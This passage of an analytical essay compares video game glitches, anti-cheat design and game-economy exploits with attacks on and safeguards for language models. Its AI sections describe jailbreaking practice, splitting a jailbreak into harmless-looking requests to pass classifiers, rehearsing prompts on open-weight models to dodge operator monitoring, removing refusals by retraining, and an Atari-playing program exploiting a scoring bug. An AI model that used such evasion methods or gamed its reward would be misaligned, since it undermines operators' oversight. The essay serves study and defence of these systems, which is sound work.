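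4. Chuck happens to carry the marker of a power-up, an item that gives Mario an ability. This had never mattered, because Chuck also carries a marker that stops Yoshi from eating him. Once Chuck is in Yoshi's mouth, the game tries to apply the effect of swallowing him. No such effect exists, so the processor jumps to a place that holds no game code.
5. From there it reaches the table of positions and runs the numbers as instructions, and they tell it to jump to the ending.

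Without step 1, the game usually crashes. Nothing in a Super Nintendo's memory marks one number as a position and another as an instruction, so the processor will run whatever numbers it reaches.

*Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019) explains what the processor does after the jump in step 4, using the authors' own tool-assisted run, which reaches the credits in 41.68 seconds. Chuck sends the processor to an address with no memory behind it, so the processor reads whatever value last passed along its wires, here a 1. It treats a pair of 1s as an instruction, which does nothing important but leaves a 23 on the wires. A pair of 23s forms another instruction, which happens to read a copy of the controller's buttons. From then on, the player's button presses help determine what the processor does.

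After several more detours, the processor reaches an instruction that happens to switch off the interruptions that would have sent it back to the start. The three players call this part "The Miracle". The processor then runs through a few hundred meaningless commands and reaches the raw controller data. The buttons on four controllers provide eight bytes of instructions per frame, which lasts a sixtieth of a second. Three frames are enough to call the game's own routine for starting the credits and then return the game to normal.

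Most pieces of this chain are harmless by themselves. A player gains nothing by collecting a coin that Yoshi has begun to eat, or by having a shell in a particular spot. A tester who found Chuck's power-up marker might have reported it as untidy and moved on, since the other marker made it irrelevant.

### Making it easy enough for a person

Long chains of actions are unreliable. If a run needs ten precise actions and the player gets each right 90% of the time, the whole chain works on only about 35% of attempts. Players can practise until they get each action right 99% of the time, but they gain more by removing steps.

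A commenter on Hackaday's article said that SethBling practised on an emulator with a script that showed exactly where to put each object, then memorised the positions. Another commenter said he set his next record, 4:49, a day later. By February a player called Carlsagan42 had finished in under two minutes, according to *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015), a short post by a web developer.

SethBling later cut the time to 54.56 seconds by doing much of the setup outside the game. Kotaku Australia's *People Can Now Beat Super Mario World In Less Than A Minute* explains that he plugged in four controllers and left chosen buttons pressed down. The held buttons supplied bytes of code that he would otherwise have had to build by moving things around the level. The previous record was 1 minute 13.32 seconds, according to Vice's *Watch Someone Beat Super Mario World in 55 Seconds*. By June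 2020, the record was 41 seconds, according to a table by Forward and colleagues. Kotaku Australia adds that people had once thought the warp nearly impossible for a human to perform.

Understanding the cause of a glitch can make an exploit simpler as well as faster. *New Credits Warp Without ACE Found by Amaraticando*, a post on TASVideos, describes a version that never runs positions as code and doesn't need 396 bouncing fish. Players had found a way to leave Yoshi holding sprites with impossible slot numbers other than 255, and the useful one was 28. The formula that p4plus2 worked out for the original glitch shows why. The table starts at 228, and 228 + 28 is 256, the address where the game stores its current mode, such as playing a level or showing the credits. Spitting out the sprite therefore writes directly to the mode, and by the same formula the number written depends on where Yoshi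 stands.

Something similar happened in *Wind Waker*. The barrier skip left runners one room from the final fight, but getting through that room depended on luck. About a year later, Kotaku Australia reported that a new trick had removed the luck and made the run faster.

Tool-assisted players stay useful even when people can perform a trick, because they show how much time is left to save. The 2019 run beat the previous one by eight frames, about 0.13 seconds, partly by cutting the final instructions from five frames to three. Its makers also had two-frame versions that worked on an emulator, but none worked on a console. Few glitch hunters could have done all this work alone. One player worked out most of the new movement, another tested many batches of instructions on real hardware, and a third explained what the processor does when no memory responds.

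### What kinds of fault players use

The credits warp is a spectacular case, not a typical one. Forward and colleagues' study of 237 Mario glitches gives some idea of what typical glitches are like. They took their list from the Super Mario Wiki and matched each glitch to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the mistakes that cause software bugs. One researcher classified the glitches in *Super Mario 64* and another classified those in the three older games. A third merged the results, and the whole team discussed them until everyone agreed. They also reproduced all but three of the glitches in the older games. For *Super Mario 64*, they relied on other people's videos "due to a lack of skill".

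Faults of time and state were the largest category, with 107 glitches, or 45%. In these, the game does things in the wrong order or keeps using outdated information. The Koopa race is an example. The most common single type, with 32 glitches, was *incomplete cleanup*, where something continues after it should have ended. In *Super Mario Bros. 3*, Mario can use a magic whistle to leave a boat for another island and then walk on the sea there, presumably because the game never turned off his ability to cross water.

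Only 42 glitches, or 18%, involved badly handled input and memory, the group that includes the overflows security engineers usually worry about most. That group shrank from half of the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) to 5% in *Super Mario 64* (1996), while time and state grew from 28% to 54%. The researchers think Nintendo's programmers made fewer simple mistakes as they gained experience and better tools, but the games became much more complex. *Super Mario Bros.* has about 8,000 lines of code, and a reconstruction of *Super Mario 64* has more than 600,000.

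Seven kinds of weakness had no entry in the catalogue. Together they account for 58 glitches, about a quarter of the total.

| Weakness missing from the catalogue | Glitches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad boundary definition | 20 | A precise jump off a wall gets Mario onto a castle roof that should be out of reach |
| Correct but surprising behaviour | 14 | Mario can collect unlimited coins by destroying a boss's fire |
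| Entity limit | 9 | The game runs out of room for sprites, so a dangerous plant is invisible |
| State exit too early | 5 | Mario gets off a shell the moment he gets on, and the level's music starts again |
| Incorrectly shared behaviour | 5 | A flying bullet acts like a lift |
| Improper correction of an illegal state | 3 | The game pushes Mario out of a wall on the wrong side |
| Failure to recheck a condition | 2 | A growing vine stops for good when it scrolls off the screen |

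The arrows that removed the *Wind Waker* barrier look like another case of an entity limit, which suggests that at least this kind of exploit isn't unique to Mario.

These percentages cover only the glitches that players found and thought worth recording on a wiki, which may differ a lot from the glitches the games contain. *Super Mario 64*, which players have studied for years, supplies 115 of the 237. Without it, the share for time and state falls from 45% to 37%. The researchers also inferred the causes without reading the code, so they may have put some glitches in the wrong group. The rough order is probably right, but I would not rely on the second digit of any of these percentages.

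Forward and colleagues offer another explanation for the oddities. Most software rejects a strange request or crashes, but games are built to keep running because a crash would destroy the player's progress. A game therefore ends up in situations nobody planned for, and the player can keep acting in them. Language models are similar because they produce a continuation for any text.

### Weird machines

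The credits warp is an example of what security researchers call programming a weird machine. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the idea grew out of describing an advanced attack as finding a machine hidden inside the target and programming it with carefully chosen inputs. The page calls Thomas Dullien's 2017 paper, *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the most notable recent attempt to formalize the idea. Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, writes that practitioners had plenty of unwritten lore about exploits but no good theory of them.

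Dullien starts with the states a program's designers intended. Mario can be small or big, for example, and Yoshi's mouth can be empty or full. A real computer can be in vastly more states, and some of them correspond to nothing the designers had in mind. Dullien calls these *weird states*. When a fault puts the computer into one, the program keeps processing each input by its usual rules, which transform one weird state into another. Anyone who learns how each input changes the state can choose a sequence of inputs to get a result they want. The inputs then work as instructions for a *weird machine*, a computer that nobody designed.

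In the credits warp, moving a shell stores a number and swallowing Chuck starts the program. Players can use the same technique to do more than reach the ending. *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, July 2026) presents a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario World* that lasts more than two and a half hours and takes total control of the game.

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) gives a precise definition of an exploit along these lines. Let V be a program as its programmer wrote it, and V↓ the version that actually runs on a machine. An attacker A is an exploit if

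there is no C such that B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓])

Here C is anything that could interact with the program within the rules of the programming language, B is the resulting behaviour, and the arrow means that one behaviour matches the other. A is an exploit if it makes the running program do something that the written program could never do.

This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. If Forward and colleagues are right about the cause of the zero-second Koopa race, it wouldn't qualify, because the program as written allows every step. Most jailbreaks wouldn't qualify either, because a model turns text into more text by the same fixed series of calculations whether it refuses a request or grants it. The designers of ordinary computers can make weird states unreachable, for instance by preventing the processor from running data as instructions. That would have stopped the credits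 warp but not the Koopa race, and it doesn't prevent jailbreaks.

*Weird Machine Compositors* (2026), however, applies the idea to the software around a model, specifically orchestration platforms, which pass text between models and other programs. It finds that two processing stages can each work correctly and still form a weird machine when one feeds the other, because the later stage accepts the earlier one's output without checking it. Chuck's two markers had a similar relationship, because the power-up marker was safe only as long as something else kept Chuck out of Yoshi's mouth. Testing each part separately would miss both problems.

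### Programs that find glitches by themselves

Security engineers often search for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for failures. Forward and colleagues found that glitch hunters don't usually do this, although in 2015 a commenter on Hackaday's article proposed running a farm of emulators on random inputs and selling the best finds to speedrunners.

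Programs that learn to play games have found glitches without anyone asking them to. *Back to Basics*, a 2018 paper by Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter on training programs to play old Atari games, describes one case. The training method makes many slightly different copies of a program, shifts the program towards the copies that score best, and repeats. In *Q\*bert*, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, a trained program finished the first level and then began hopping seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game never moved on to the next level, the cubes flashed, and the score climbed to nearly a million points before time ran out.

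The program turned an oddity into a reliable exploit without first explaining it, the stage that took the *Super Mario World* players so much work. It didn't need an explanation because it kept whatever behaviour raised its score. This also limits what such a program will find, since a trick that works only after six useless steps, like most parts of the credits warp, would not raise the score along the way. Automated searches for jailbreaks rely on the same kind of signal, usually from a second model that grades the answers, so they are likely to be best at finding attacks where partial success is visible.

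### How people attack language models

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. The researchers interviewed them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each one to suggest others. The group was mostly men and included professors, software engineers, an artist, a student and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

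Glitch hunters would recognize their motives. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Some worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in public, and a few did it for a living. All of them said they meant no harm, but the researchers had recruited people who shared their attacks openly, and anyone with criminal motives would be unlikely to admit them in an interview. The study is therefore good evidence only about hobbyists.

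Participants mostly worked by trial and error. One described spending an hour or two in a sort of trance, trying variations of an idea. Apart from the professionals, most estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Few kept proper records, though many thought they should. They picked up each other's ideas on Twitter, Reddit and private chat channels, altered them and passed them on, which one participant compared to improvised comedy. They were also careful about credit. One who had written a widely read collection of jailbreaks insisted that most of them were other people's work.

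Inie and colleagues sorted what they heard into 12 broad strategies and 35 specific techniques. The techniques went out of date faster than the strategies. Similarly, in *Wind Waker*, the method for getting past the barrier didn't work in the other version of the game, but knowing that someone had got past it gave players good reason to keep looking.

Hardly anyone could say why an attack worked. Participants talked about magic and alchemy, and one described the process as "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks". They also couldn't predict how long an attack would last. One noticed that a well-known form of prompt injection failed against Anthropic's model and wondered whether the whole problem had begun and ended within 2022. Another called prompt injection "currently unfixable", which has proved much closer to the truth.

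### Where the likeness holds

Combining harmless parts also works against AI models. A jailbreak may consist of several requests that would each pass a classifier, just as moving a shell three pixels to the left isn't suspicious by itself. An operator that judges each message separately can miss the attack, like the tester who finds Chuck's power-up marker and sees no problem. Players and attackers both share their methods, but sharing may be more effective against models because anyone can copy and paste a prompt, whereas someone who watches SethBling reach the credits in under a minute still needs hours of practice to do the same.

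Exact repetition transfers poorly from games to AI models, at least to hosted ones. A *Super Mario World* player can bounce fish until the random numbers are right, but a hosted model's random numbers come from the operator's machines, which users can't access. Participants in the interview study found that a prompt that worked one day could fail the next.

An attacker often doesn't need exact repetition, though. A step that works one time in ten would ruin most speedruns, because each failure can end the run. Someone with a jailbreak that works one time in ten can expect nine failures before the first success, but ten attempts may take only a few minutes. The main drawback for the attacker is that each failure gives the defender a chance to notice. An operator who tries a reported jailbreak once and sees a refusal has learned very little, because an attack that works one time in ten needs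 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The largest difference between game glitches and jailbreaks is how well people can explain them. Once p4plus2 had found the faulty sum, 228 + 255, players knew what the glitch could and couldn't do, and a programmer could have fixed it by rejecting any slot number that doesn't exist. Researchers can sometimes find parts of a language model that affect refusals, but for most jailbreaks nobody has an explanation that exact. This slows attackers down, because they have to guess at better versions instead of calculating them. But it hurts defenders more, because an attacker needs only one working prompt and can use it without understanding it, while a developer who trains a model to refuse that prompt without knowing why it worked can't work out which other prompts would succeed for the same reason.

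## Deciding what users can hold and inspect

The players who analyzed the credits warp had a complete copy of *Super Mario World*, and Nintendo couldn't stop them from studying it. Anyone who releases a game or an AI model therefore has to decide which parts to give users and which to keep on their own servers. Makers of online games have a lot of experience with that decision.

### Why an online game can't trust the player's computer

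An online game runs partly in a *client*, the program on the player's computer that draws the picture and reads the mouse and keyboard, and partly on a *server*, the operator's computer that passes information between players. Because players control their own computers, they can change what the client does and what it sends.

*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) describes a small demonstration of the problem by a researcher named Lehtonen, who built a number-guessing game. The client worked out who had won each battle and reported the result, so a cheater could win by altering or replaying a single message. The same trick stopped working after Lehtonen moved the calculation to the server.

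Commercial games use this remedy too. The client sends only what the player wants to do, such as walk forward or fire, and the server works out what happens. A player can't cross the map in an instant by sending a false position, because the server doesn't accept positions from the client.

This takes computing power, which the operator has to supply, because the server must simulate or check every action. It also adds delay. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to reach the server and the reply takes another 40, the player waits 80 milliseconds to see the result of pressing a key, and players of fast shooters notice even small delays. Many games therefore have the client show a predicted result immediately and correct it if the server's result differs.

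Checking moves doesn't protect secrets, though. The simplest kind of server sends everyone's position to every client many times a second, and each client draws only what its player should see. The position of an opponent behind a wall is therefore in the cheater's computer even when the opponent isn't on the screen. A *wallhack* is a cheat that finds this position and draws the opponent's outline over the wall. The server's move checks don't detect it, because the cheater sends only legal moves.

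### Sending less data

Chamberlain, the anti-cheat lead for Riot Games' shooter *Valorant*, described how the game came to withhold these positions. A wallhack can't display a position that the server hasn't sent. Riot's earlier game *League of Legends* already withheld them, and a producer asked whether *Valorant* could too. The resulting system, called Fog of War, took several attempts.

In the prototype, the server drew a line from each player's viewpoint to the centre of each opponent, and stopped sending the player updates about an opponent if a wall blocked the line. This hid too much. A player can often see an opponent's shoulder while the opponent's centre is still behind a corner, so opponents appeared late or stayed invisible. Chamberlain then tried ten lines per opponent, which still missed small visible parts.

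Network delay caused another problem. If the server waits until an opponent is visible before sending the position, the position arrives too late. Chamberlain's answer was to enlarge the box around each opponent by

speed × look-ahead time

where the look-ahead time is longer than the expected delay. With a look-ahead of 0.1 seconds, for example, the box around an opponent running at 5 metres per second grows by half a metre, and the server sends the position just before the opponent comes round the corner.

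In a ten-player match, the server made more than 350 visibility checks in every *frame*, or update cycle. Each check used ten lines, for a total of more than 3,500 lines per frame. This doubled the time each frame took, which in effect cut the server from 128 updates a second to 64.

The version that worked uses a table made before anyone plays. A program divides the map into small blocks and records which blocks are visible from which others, so during a match the server only has to look up two blocks. The table counts a pair as visible if any part of one block is visible from any part of the other, so the server errs towards sending too much. Fog of War now takes less than 2% of the server's frame time, and sending fewer messages saves the server some work.

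Because the message arrives early, a wallhack can still show an opponent for a short time before the opponent appears. Chamberlain says only that Fog of War "drastically reduces" the time for which enemy positions are available, and PC Gamer's *Valorant's war against cheaters escalates as aimbots and wallhacks appear* reported that cheaters were using wallhacks during the game's test period. Fog of War also doesn't stop *aimbots*, cheats that aim the player's gun, from targeting opponents the player can legitimately see.

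Withholding data also caused bugs for honest players. A player who came upon an opponent defusing a bomb might see them standing idle, because the client had never received the message that the defusing had begun. Riot's engineers built a general system for bringing clients up to date, which Chamberlain says was possible only because they had started on security so early. He also had the server record how often it treated each character as visible. It treated one character, Jett, as visible far too often, because a sound from one of her abilities was stuck in an inaudible loop. Without that record, Riot might not have noticed that it was sending her position to cheaters.

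### Guarding the player's machine

Some data has to reach the client. An operator who wants to protect it there faces what security researchers call a *man-at-the-end* attacker, someone who has physical access to the machine and can tamper with its hardware and software. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, call game cheats one of the most widespread attacks of this kind. Such an attacker doesn't need to break in and can take as long as they like, so many defences aim only to slow them down.

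Anti-cheat software has responded by taking more and more control of the player's computer. Windows runs code at two levels of privilege. Ordinary programs run in *user mode*, where each has its own memory and needs permission to read another's. Code in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, can read and change almost everything. An anti-cheat program in user mode has no more power than a cheat in user mode, and a cheat that gets into the kernel can hide from it.

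Most leading anti-cheat systems on Windows now run partly in the kernel. This favors them over cheats, because Windows is supposed to load only signed code into the kernel, and Microsoft's signature is available to anti-cheat makers but not to cheat makers. If an anti-cheat starts with the game, however, a cheat may already have changed the system that the anti-cheat relies on. The most advanced ones therefore start when the computer boots and check the kernel from then on.

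In *Watching the Watchers*, Collins, Muench and Chothia tested the anti-cheat systems of 11 popular shooters and found that the most effective ran in the kernel from start-up. They still found cheats on sale for all 11 games, although cheats for the better-defended games were more expensive and less reliable. Some cheats now use separate hardware to read the game's memory. The paper presents the *hypervisor*, a layer of software beneath the operating system, as the next battleground.

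Players bear much of the burden. A kernel program can crash the whole computer, and an attacker who takes control of it can reach everything on the machine. A *PC Gamer* writer had to disable Vanguard, the anti-cheat for *Valorant*, to run a simple program that monitors the processor. Alangari and Alharbi cite a legal analysis arguing that EU privacy law generally requires anti-cheat software to get a player's informed consent before scanning anything beyond the game itself. The analysis also found that most games' policies describe their anti-cheat only vaguely.

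| Remedy | Delay | Server load | Access to the player's computer | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking moves on the server | Some, which the client can hide by guessing | High, because the server simulates every action | None | Wallhacks and aimbots |
| Sending less data | None if positions arrive slightly early | Under 2% of frame time in *Valorant*, after much work | None | Aimbots, and brief early glimpses of opponents |
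| Guarding the player's machine | No network delay | Little | Up to full access from start-up | Cheats on sale for all 11 games tested |

In *VALORANT Anti-Cheat*, Riot Games describes first making the game itself as resistant to cheating as it can, by checking movement on the server and hiding player positions. It then uses Vanguard and other measures to make cheats expensive to develop. That order seems right, because information that never reaches the client doesn't need to be protected there.

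Cloud gaming takes the same idea further by running the whole game on the operator's machines and sending the player only video, which adds delay. Alangari and Alharbi think this could end the arms race in its current form. I doubt it, because they also mention aimbots that run on a separate machine and need only the picture, which a cloud game still has to send.

### What open weights give away

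A hosted AI model is much like a cloud game, because the operator can watch it, limit its use and change it. An open-weight model is more like a cartridge that the developer has sold, and its licence may even allow the owner to alter it. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to TechInformed, its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model.

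Open weights are harder to defend than most online games. Riot can require players to install its Vanguard anti-cheat software because they need Riot's servers to play. Someone running an open-weight model needs nothing further from its developer, so the developer can't demand access to their computer. It can't run server-side checks either, because the model doesn't run on its servers. The developer can rely only on safeguards built into the model and on what it chose to leave out of the model.

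Safeguards built into a model work poorly once users can alter it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with nine methods that retrained a model or interfered with its internal states. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method, and kept only results where the model lost at most 10% of its score on a test of general ability. They rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the worst attack, including five versions of a single model that other researchers had specially trained to resist attacks.

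A convincing answer can still be wrong, so 0.74 doesn't mean that three quarters of the answers would have helped a criminal. The 10% limit matters because, without it, some attacks produced models that complied readily but had lost much of the ability that would make their help dangerous. These 21 models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Claims about defences need similar care. Researchers who propose them often report that a defended model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences withstood only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them.

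Users don't have to retrain a model themselves, because anyone can publish an altered one for others to download, much as one cheat maker can supply many players. In a trial of a counter-terrorism benchmark, open-weight models altered to remove their refusals showed an "almost complete absence of guardrails" (CTC Sentinel, 2026).

Davies, who attacks models for the UK's AI Security Institute, has seen far more progress in securing hosted models than in securing models whose weights attackers can change. He reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about 10 minutes to break one hosted model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. He attributes the improvement mainly to companies' deliberate investment, for instance in classifiers, rather than to models becoming more capable.

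Hosting makes that investment possible but doesn't guarantee it, so a defender can infer little about how hard a model is to break from the fact that it is hosted. Davies's team has broken every model it has tested, including the one that took seven hours. With another model, it needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, presumably because the company had concentrated on biology. The time needed to break the latest models from different companies also varied, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

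Developers who intend to release weights can at least host the model first. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which it offered through its own service on July 16 and planned to release as weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint British and American evaluation of the model. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives a developer time to reconsider. But watching how people use the hosted version won't show what they could do with the weights, so testers need to try altering the model before release.

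### Removing knowledge before release

Fog of War works because the client doesn't hold the hidden information. The nearest equivalent for an open-weight model is to keep dangerous knowledge out of its training data, so that an attacker who removes its refusals can extract little of that knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the total. A looser version passed some of these documents to a classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

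O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with questions on biology that is harmless in itself but overlaps with weapons work. Multiple-choice tests can mislead, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version of the test without answer choices.

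The filtered models resisted retraining on about 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, far more than defences added after training could withstand. But this retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can do that much could easily do more. They suspect good training text would be harder to get than computing time, since the questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

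Filtering didn't stop models from answering well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Additional training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material did prevent this, but no defence tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. A person who already has the right document may gain less from a model's help, though a model could still explain a text the person doesn't understand.

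This weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an operator could filter a model's training data and then give the model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it serves trusted users. The database would stay on the operator's machines, and the server would release information only to someone with a reason to see it, which is closer to Fog of War than anything a developer can do with open weights.

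In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

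| Model size (parameters) | Tokens to undo filtering alone | Tokens to undo filtering with suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio rises with size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger. The largest model used slightly different settings, so the last step isn't a perfect comparison. But the absolute numbers are tiny. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and two million is about twenty. The suppressed models also became somewhat worse at biology, the field closest to medicine.

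These models gave way after 100,000 tokens, while the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 300 million, but the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi's target was the performance of a small unfiltered model that probably knew little medicine, and a model can quickly learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers without learning much medicine. Anyone comparing claims of resistance to tampering should therefore check what each team counted as undoing the defence before comparing token counts.

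### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro lost so little hacking skill

Moonshot tried removal on a far larger model. It found that its models got better at exploiting software during training, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later practice stage. Moonshot removed both for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

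Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without the removals, using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version without the removals and 33.3% for the older K3.

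The score had risen by 57.2 points since K3, and the removals reversed 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. The effect looks better when measured by failures, because the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the model is still dangerous, since it breaks into four out of five targets.

Removal probably achieved so little for two reasons. The first is that Moonshot filtered only the later training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with further training, so it started with whatever K3 already knew about hacking. The second reason is harder to fix. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering suits precise facts that come from a small set of documents, and they expect it to do little about general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking fits neither description well, because it consists largely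 of reading code, spotting mistakes and testing ideas, which are also the skills of a good programmer. In *Valorant*, the server can withhold an opponent's position because an honest player has no use for it yet, but an honest user of a coding model needs most of the skills that a hacker needs.

Moonshot doesn't claim to have made the model harmless. It says it didn't want an open release to exceed what the best closed models could already do. It also argues that open access helps people who defend software, such as those checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Both points are reasonable, but neither depends on whether the removals worked. It would be useful if other developers also published results with and without their removals.

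### Where hosting fails to protect

Keeping the weights on a server doesn't stop attackers from practising on a similar open-weight model, the risk that Bengio and colleagues raised. An attacker could try 10,000 prompts on a downloaded model, with nobody watching, and send only the best 20 to the hosted one. Many of the 20 may fail, just as some glitches work on an emulator but not on a console, and hosted models also have classifiers that the attacker couldn't practise against. But an operator who relies on noticing large numbers of failed attempts may not notice this attacker.

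Some operators also let customers retrain a hosted model on their own data without giving them the weights, which gives customers some of the control that hosting is supposed to withhold. Operators check this data, but Hossain and colleagues cite research in which data passed such checks and still weakened the model's safeguards. An operator that offers retraining should therefore test the retrained model as well as the data.

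Users can also learn from a hosted model's answers, just as an aimbot can use the picture from a cloud game. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, some of the ability Anthropic kept on its servers ended up in weights that anyone can download and run without Anthropic's classifiers.

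Other developers catch up even without copying. The AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. It called their growing hacking ability "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Hosting a model can therefore keep a dangerous ability behind classifiers and account checks for only a few months, unless the developers of open-weight models find a much more effective way to remove it than Moonshot's.

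## Protecting shared economies and AI agents that control assets

Keeping the rules on a server stops players from lying about their moves, but it doesn't help when an honest move pays too much. The designers of *Habitat*, Lucasfilm's online world of the late 1980s, had a "prime directive" not to trust players' computers, according to *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990). They broke it in a few places where they thought cheating wouldn't matter, and players cheated in exactly those places. But some players multiplied the world's money supply by five overnight without tampering with anything, by buying goods from one machine and selling them to another for more.

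### Where a game's money comes from

Money enters an online game through *sources*, such as rewards for finishing a quest, and leaves it through *sinks*, such as repair fees. Designers also call them faucets and drains. Trade between players moves money around without changing the total, so over any period

change in money supply = money from sources − money into sinks

A new *Habitat* player started with 2,000 Tokens, the local currency, and got another 100 for each day they logged in. Vending machines called Vendroids were a sink, taking the Tokens players spent out of circulation. Pawn Machines, which bought goods back, were a source. Items also had sources and sinks. A Vendroid made each item "out of thin air" (Farmer, 1988, *Habitat Anecdotes*), so the machine could never run out of stock.

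If sources keep adding currency faster than sinks remove it, players bid up the prices of scarce goods, and newcomers can't afford them. The game also gets more boring when its economy is out of balance, according to the designer Raph Koster (Koster (2004), in *Astromech Stats*, an essay about *Star Wars Galaxies*). An economy exploit adds a source that the designers didn't plan, so the existing sinks no longer remove enough currency.

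### The dolls and the crystal balls

To make shopping more interesting, *Habitat*'s designers gave each Vendroid its own prices. By mistake, they priced two items below what the Pawn Machines paid for them. Players could buy Dolls for 75 Tokens and pawn them for 100. Across town, they could buy Crystal Balls for 18,000 and pawn them for 30,000.

A player who puts all their money into dolls gains a third on every trip, and one who puts it all into Crystal Balls gains two thirds. Someone with only the starting 2,000 Tokens can buy 26 dolls, sell them for 2,600 and finish the first trip with 2,650. After eight trips they have 19,725 and can afford a Crystal Ball. Seven more trips bring them to 451,725. The table compares this with a duplication exploit that doubles the player's wealth each time.

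| Completed cycles | Tokens from the price error | Tokens from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 32,000 |
| 8 | 19,725 | 512,000 |
| 12 | 103,725 | 8,192,000 |
| 15 | 451,725 | 65,536,000 |

The real players probably needed more trips than this, because the eighth trip involves carrying 197 dolls across town. Farmer recalls that they bought a lot of boxes first and that the whole thing took many hours. At least three of them ended up with between 100,000 and 500,000 Tokens each.

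The doubling column also overstates what duplication earns. The Pawn Machine paid 100 Tokens for each doll, however many it had already bought, but someone who copies swords usually has to sell them to other players at a falling price. The number of swords therefore grows faster than the money they bring in, and that money comes at other players' expense.

The operators noticed the next morning, when a daily report showed that the money supply had quintupled. They suspected a software bug and wondered why nobody had reported one. They looked for players with enormous bank balances and wrote to the two richest. The players replied that they had got the money "fair and square" and wouldn't say how. After much pleading, they explained, and the operators corrected the prices.

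The players apparently kept the money. They spent it on treasure hunts for everyone else, which Morningstar and Farmer thought turned out well, though Farmer admits he was furious at first. The player who had planned the scheme later ran for sheriff and won by a landslide, even though Farmer asked about his campaign funds at the public debate.

The effect was so large partly because *Habitat* was tiny. If three players held all the new money, together they had between 300,000 and 1.5 million Tokens. For that to quintuple the supply, there must have been between 75,000 and 375,000 Tokens before, or roughly what 40 to 190 new players started with.

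### Free minerals in *EVE Online*

The starbase exploit in *EVE Online*, a space game run by CCP Games, lasted far longer. *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (CCP Lilith, 2009) presents the company's own investigation. Players could build starbases where reactors turned rare minerals from moons into more valuable materials once an hour. To save computing time, the program didn't check reactors that had no supply link, assuming they couldn't be running. But each reactor stored a marker showing that it had produced something in the previous hour, and only that check would have cleared the marker. If a player ran a reactor normally and then cut off its supplies, the storage silo kept collecting a new batch every hour, even though the reactor was using no minerals.

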